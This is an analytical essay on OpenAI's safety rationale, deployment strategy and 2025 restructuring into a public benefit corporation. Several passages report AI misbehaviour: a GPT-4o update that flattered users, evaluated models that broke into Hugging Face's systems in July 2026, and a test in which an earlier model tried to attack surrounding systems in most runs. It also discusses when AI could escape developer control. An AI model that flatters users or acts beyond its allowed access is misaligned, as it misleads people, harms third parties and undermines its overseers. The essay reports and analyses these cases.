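*Sam Altman*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes a footnote from the 2023 plan about whether AGI would come soon or late and whether takeoff would be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was AGI soon with a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff with late AGI would presumably be safer, but he thought that early AGI made a slow takeoff more likely. If AGI came soon, he expected easier coordination between laboratories and "less of a compute overhang", meaning less spare computing power that a developer could suddenly put to use.

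The second point depends on chips getting cheaper and more plentiful every year, whether or not anyone is working on AGI. If researchers discover how to build AGI late in this process, many machines will already be able to run it, and its developers can scale it up at once. If they discover it early, when AGI needs nearly all the hardware they can afford, each further step has to wait for new chips and data centres, which take time to build and are hard to hide. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, gave an example in which the price of compute halves every two and a half years. After 20 years without serious work on AI, compute is 256 times cheaper, and hardware that would have cost $7 trillion costs $27 billion.

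Readers of the footnote found a gap in it. One pointed out that in 2023 developers could still increase their spending on compute enormously, so AGI that came soon would still have plenty of room to scale. Another replied that Altman probably had a pause in mind: if everyone stopped for ten years, AGI might then run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The argument therefore applies mostly to a long pause in research while chip-making continues. It is a decent argument against such a pause, but OpenAI needed one for going fast, and researchers working at a moderate pace would also use up much of the spare hardware as it appears.

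OpenAI's own spending is a bigger problem for the argument. If a chip shortage keeps takeoff slow, then anyone who wants a slow takeoff should not try to end the shortage. In early 2024, the press reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more chips, and *Sam Altman's chip ambitions* later noted that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. In 2026, Altman listed "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" among the things OpenAI does that look weird. He explained it by a belief in universal prosperity and didn't mention the overhang.

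The best reply in the *chip ambitions* thread is that chips put to use as soon as they are made are not spare. On this view, developers see what each new batch makes possible, so progress stays continuous. Chips designed for today's networks also may not run a very different kind of AI. I find this only partly convincing, because a company can move chips from serving customers to training a new model whenever it likes. And if AGI comes from networks similar to today's, as OpenAI seems to expect, specialised chips will suit it well.

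### Objections from March 2023

Scott Alexander, whose essay on openness Sutskever had answered in 2016, thought OpenAI was not following its own plan. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that a company that believed in gradual release would publish a system, wait until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could from it, and then publish the next. Instead, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 soon after, though nobody thought society had adapted to any of them.

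Alexander also argued that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline" because they draw money and rivals into the field and bring dangerous AI closer. In 2022, forecasters on Metaculus expected superintelligence around 2043. By March 2023 their estimate had moved to 2031, which left safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander thought this was something of an overreaction, but the forecasts made in late 2026 give even earlier dates.

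Alexander set out the replies himself, since OpenAI hadn't. One was that careful developers with a two-year lead over careless ones can choose when to use it up by slowing down. Two extra years spent studying nearly dangerous systems are worth more than two years spent stopping chatbots from swearing, so they should hurry now and slow down later. Another was that progress now might bring an early, survivable accident that frightens governments into acting while there is still time. He answered that nobody keeps a lead. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. OpenAI and Anthropic were still swapping first place in the autumn of 2026, so he seems to have been right. It is harder to say how much of the race OpenAI caused. A commenter in the *Sam Altman* discussion thought ChatGPT had sped it up massively, while another pointed out that OpenAI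 had postponed GPT-4 partly to avoid doing so.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, made a more basic objection. Altman had sent him a draft, and Soares published his notes beside the final wording in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023). He didn't think releasing weak systems would prevent the one-shot problems or smooth out the sharp changes he expected. Altman's draft had said gradual release would "avoid" a one-shot scenario, and the final version says "minimize". Soares also wrote that if progress in capabilities stopped at once, safety researchers would have many years of work to catch up on, much of it in understanding how existing models work. Altman then added a sentence saying that safety must progress faster relative to capabilities. Soares complained that such edits allowed for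 his view without engaging with it.

The disagreement is about whether there is a threshold at which AI suddenly becomes able to escape its developers' control. An AI that can't escape may behave well because it has no alternative, in which case its good behaviour is little evidence of how an AI that could escape would behave. If AI gains that ability in one step, the first real test will come only after developers have lost the chance to practise. Several people in the LessWrong discussion thought such a sudden change was implausible, and one put the probability at 1–5%. Another made probably the best case for Altman, arguing that if we are in danger because we can't learn by trial and error as usual, it isn't crazy to look for a way to make trial and error possible.

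### A fault that release exposed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Willison (2025) found the company's first explanation thin but welcomed the fuller one of 2 May, comparing it to a good postmortem of a service outage. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. The company said it would test for sycophancy before launches, treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and try some updates on volunteers first.

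The loop worked here roughly as Altman had described it. The public found a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, and OpenAI reversed it in days and changed its procedures. But some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI went ahead because the measurements looked good. So a more cautious company might have caught the fault without exposing the public to it.

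### An accident before release

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes Altman calling it "a significant security incident". TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that two models were involved, one of them not yet public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

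Iterative deployment offers little protection against this kind of accident, because the harm came before any release of the newer model. OpenAI had applied its stronger protections to the products it sold. It said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the incident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI accepted that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

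OpenAI learned from the accident and built a test that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while the new model, Astra, never did. This is encouraging, though OpenAI ran the test itself and modelled it on a failure it already knew about. By 10 August, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). They were responding to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosing accidents in testing, so institutions can apparently begin to adapt when companies tell them what went wrong, even without a product launch.

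We can't know from either case what would have happened if OpenAI had released its models more slowly. With longer gaps between releases, testers might have caught the GPT-4o fault, or OpenAI might have found it later in a more capable model. Slower development might have left more time to secure the test systems before July 2026, or a less careful rival might have had the first such accident. Comparing OpenAI with other companies doesn't answer the question, because they set their pace partly in response to OpenAI's. Faults that nobody noticed are also missing from the record. And the strategy is mainly meant for the arrival of AGI, while these cases involve weaker systems.

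### Which conditions has OpenAI met?

OpenAI has become more cautious, at least since the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it judged that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model is too dangerous to develop or release without further safeguards. It paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI might be the first leading laboratory to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI's new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what it takes to run the models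 it covers.

But OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and Not For Private Gain points out that the company hadn't updated it since April 2025. OpenAI therefore had to work out the safeguards for Astra when it already had the model.

The condition on outside audits is partly met. The Preparedness Framework provides for third parties to evaluate models and test safeguards. OpenAI wrote a newer document in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. It says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, and this weaker version is the one California can enforce with penalties. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the July incident, but only after the harm had occurred. OpenAI's accounts of restarting its largest training run describe new safety requirements but mention no independent review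 before the restart. The leading laboratories have not announced a limit on the growth of compute.

Whether OpenAI has changed its release plans depends on how much change counts as significant. It delayed Astra and initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. It released Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

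## How the move to a for-profit company changed the rationale

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and its agreements with two state governments are better evidence of which parts of the founding rationale still bind it than its blog posts or release policies are. OpenAI can rewrite a post or policy whenever it likes, but it has much less freedom to change the certificate or the agreements.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

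When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019, it said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing, staff and AI supercomputers over the next few years. Its donors had given about $135 million. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors. The nonprofit would own any returns above those limits, and it kept control of the company.

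Hardly any investment returns a hundredfold, so the cap on investors' returns would have little effect unless OpenAI built AGI and captured a large part of the world economy. In that case, most of the money would go to a charity meant to benefit everyone. Investors also agreed to put the Charter first. In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that "AGI technologies are explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's licence didn't cover AGI, so OpenAI could have decided not to sell it, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

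Even OpenAI's critics liked this design. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* describes it as a way to use market forces without letting them overwhelm the charitable purpose.

### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 structure

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and have a public benefit corporation (PBC) run the whole business. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would own some shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

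OpenAI's restructuring faced scrutiny from two state attorneys general. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had opened a review that October, and Rob Bonta of California was also investigating. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after "engagement and prompting" by both. OpenAI announced this in May 2025, along with the end of the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many such efforts.

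Critics still objected to the revised plan. In its follow-up letter, Not For Private Gain warned that the PBC's directors would not have to put the mission above everything else, although the old company's operating agreement had required this. That month, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) answered a separate petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, accusing them of "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus. The Attorneys General took a position between the two sides, and OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025.

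| Promise | 2019 to 2025 | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on investors' returns | Yes, with the excess going to the nonprofit | None |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Mission ahead of profit | In every decision | In safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit's control | It managed the business | It appoints the PBC's directors and can veto on safety |
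| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No separate right |
| Assist clause | In the Charter, which investors had to put first | In the Charter, but not in the PBC's certificate |

### What the nonprofit gained and lost in money

The OpenAI Foundation received shares worth about $130 billion, along with a warrant that entitles it to more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The stake implied that OpenAI was worth $500 billion, so the company would have to reach roughly $5 trillion (ignoring any new shares), which takes growth of about 17% a year for 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant would bring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, and most of this is presumably the warrant.

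Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. OpenAI hasn't published the details of its old caps, but suppose that investors and employees could have taken $1 trillion before the rest went to the nonprofit. At a value of $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing under the old rules, against $130 billion under the new ones. At $5 trillion, it would have received about $4 trillion under the old rules, against $1.3 trillion plus the warrant under the new ones. The two arrangements are equal at about $1.35 trillion. So the Foundation gave up most of what it would have received if AGI made OpenAI enormously valuable, in return for much more if OpenAI has ordinary success, which is a strange trade for an organisation that expects to build AGI.

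In OpenAI's favour, the Foundation can spend its new money before AGI arrives, whereas profits above a cap might never have come. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States. But it gave only about $41 million in grants in 2025. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, which is under 1% of its holdings. US law would require a private foundation to spend about 5%.

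Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed. The directors who can halt a dangerous model work for the Foundation, a charity that gets a large bonus if the company grows fast enough. The Foundation's 26% stake already gives it an interest in growth, but the warrant's deadline adds pressure to grow quickly.

### Did the mission need the money?

OpenAI defends the change by saying that the mission needs capital and that the nonprofit is still in control. The claim about capital has held up well. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), more than ten times Sutskever's 2017 estimate for all the hardware AGI would need. A laboratory funded by donations would have dropped out of the race years ago, and on the founders' view it would then have had no influence over how AGI turned out.

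But OpenAI's reason for wanting the money has changed. In 2019 it wanted billions to build AGI under a charity's control. In February 2026 it wrote that demand for AI was surging and that meeting it took "compute, distribution, and capital". Any fast-growing company would tell its investors roughly the same thing. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had raised its commercial goals "from means to end", and the removal of the caps on investors' returns fits this reading better than OpenAI's own. OpenAI had already raised billions with the caps in place, though nothing close to $110 billion at once, so to justify removing them it needed to show that investors would refuse the larger sums on the old terms.

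Altman's explanation for ending the caps is also in tension with the founders' fear of a single winner. If many companies of similar strength will build AGI, capping OpenAI's profits matters less, but it also matters less whether OpenAI is one of them.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) goes further than most critics. She compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that, despite their quite different legal structures, all three put money first when it conflicts with their mission. If she is right, the founders were wrong to expect a nonprofit newcomer to behave better than Google. The financial pressure she describes is real, but her conclusion seems too sweeping, since OpenAI did pause some training and delay a model in the summer of 2026.

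*Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from the consumer group Public Citizen, argues that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, when the board failed to remove Altman. If so, the nonprofit gave up less in 2025 than the table suggests, because it had already lost much of its power in practice.

### How much control the nonprofit kept

The nonprofit kept its power because the Attorneys General insisted on it. OpenAI accepted 20 conditions, most of which appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). In California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that he had secured concessions to prioritise safety and to keep charitable assets for their purpose. (He also mentioned a commitment to stay in California, which is the first condition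 in the agreement.)

Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors. It can also remove them, but shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The Foundation's 26% stake is not enough to block such a vote by itself. Its powers last only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its own board may decide to give up. It would have to give Bonta 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, so that he could go to court, but it doesn't need his permission.

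The larger weakness is that the two boards overlap, so most of the people who supervise the company are supervising themselves. Not For Private Gain suggests that if their loyalty is mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's powers chiefly protect them from big shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers as a defence against a takeover by Musk.

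The strongest condition is that, on safety and security matters, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Ordinary PBC directors balance the two. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". It also hasn't made public the contract that contains the committee's approval right or the September 2024 board resolution that gives the committee its authority.

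In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary papers to sell shares to the public, as Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reported. The California agreement would still apply, because OpenAI cannot end it without the state's written consent. But public shareholders would add to the pressure on everything outside the safety exception, including lobbying.

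### Where the assist clause stands in law

The Charter's assist clause survived the restructuring, but its legal position is weak. It isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain argues that it would have to be there to bind the company. The Attorneys General did negotiate over the Charter as a whole. A lawyer in Jennings's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got", and according to the Delaware Department of Justice, the PBC will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission.

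OpenAI promised slightly less in California, where the agreement says the PBC will "publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use". Critics often say that the PBC had to *adopt* the Charter, which is stronger than the California wording. If OpenAI ignored the clause, Bonta could argue in San Francisco's Superior Court that a company which uses these principles has to follow them. OpenAI could answer that it only promised to post a document and has never agreed to any particular deal with a rival. It is hard to guess who would win.

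OpenAI could also try to edit the Charter. The California agreement lists which changes need the Foundation's written approval and which need advance notice to the Attorney General, and neither list includes changes to the Charter. Delaware is entitled to notice of significant changes in governance, which might include an edit to the Charter.

The restructuring may have strengthened the clause in one way. OpenAI's Charter puts the clause under the heading "Long-term safety", so a director could argue that whether to invoke it is a safety decision and that the board must therefore ignore what standing aside would cost shareholders. Nobody seems to have tested this argument.

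OpenAI could clarify some of this in the annual report that the PBC must publish on its progress toward the mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to confirm the clause and explain how it would carry the clause out, but the agreement doesn't require either. OpenAI hadn't published a report by September 2026 and doesn't appear to have published one since, though this is hard to confirm.

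### The principles of April 2026

The Charter has four principles: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and a cooperative orientation. In April 2026 Altman set out five others: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He wrote that OpenAI's goal is to put "truly general AI" in as many people's hands as possible. In a separate statement, OpenAI said it wanted to give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

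This is closer to the founders' position in 2015, when they wanted to distribute AI itself and Altman wrote of individual empowerment, than to the Charter. It also makes it harder for OpenAI to stand aside, because a company that wants to give general AI to billions of people has an obvious reason to build it, sell it and buy the necessary computers. In the Charter, OpenAI cited AGI's effects on society to justify being at the frontier, but Altman now cites shared prosperity to justify the spending.

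Altman replaces the promise to assist a rival with an expectation that there will be "periods" when OpenAI has to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't say what would start such a period, and he doesn't promise to stop competing. Still, this approach would allow a joint slowdown, which suits the present race better than a promise to assist a rival does.

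In the same document, Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't mention the Charter or explain why the promise to assist had gone. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets the new principles as a turn from a future AGI toward present political questions. In its policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work. Yet the Charter was still on its website in September 2026, with the assist clause intact. OpenAI therefore has two sets of principles, and its agreements with the states refer to the Charter, which it now talks about less than the new principles.

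### The missing word "safely"

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the mission in its 2024 tax filing, released in November 2025. The mission is now to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, first noticed the change. *OpenAI Report Card* treats it as evidence that OpenAI removed safety from its mission.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Fortune wrote that every earlier tax filing contained the word, but it doesn't appear in the goal Lévesque quotes from OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption, or in the mission statement in the 2018 Charter. The filing also didn't change OpenAI's legal duties, because the California agreement fixes the mission as the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Delaware's summary of that mission includes the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The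 edit may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but the limits on its duty to put safety ahead of profit matter much more.

Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as *building* AGI, when the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. This slip is probably more telling than the previous one, because the founders chose building AGI as a means to that mission, and the assist clause makes sense only if building remains a means.

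### What the Safety and Security Committee has done

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee and sits only on the Foundation's board, testified in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more information had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the nonprofit's control is real. But he was testifying for an organisation on trial, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the delays were too short to matter.

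Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring at the trial. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The committee consists of part-time directors, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff.

It is also unclear what the committee knew before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". They resumed such tests on 7 July, three days after the models crashed an internal server. The agreements cover safety decisions like these. The committee may oversee development as well as releases, so it could have stepped in if somebody had told it.

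In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It found possible breaches of three: the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The verdict is fairly restrained for a group that opposed the restructuring, though the number of presumptions shows how little outsiders can check.

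The OpenAI Foundation had a year to appoint a second director who doesn't sit on the PBC's board, and on 9 September it chose Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum. It also reports that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement, while Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally held Cerebras shares. The PBC's board decides which of its own members count as independent.

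### What Musk's defeat leaves open

Musk lost his lawsuit in May 2026, but the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI is still serving its mission. In Delaware, the Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity". Musk did not sue on humanity's behalf, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta reserved all his rights when he agreed not to oppose the restructuring. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Bonta's office is now investigating the Hugging Face incident. That investigation could be the first official test of whether OpenAI puts its mission ahead of its shareholders on safety, as it agreed to do in 2025.
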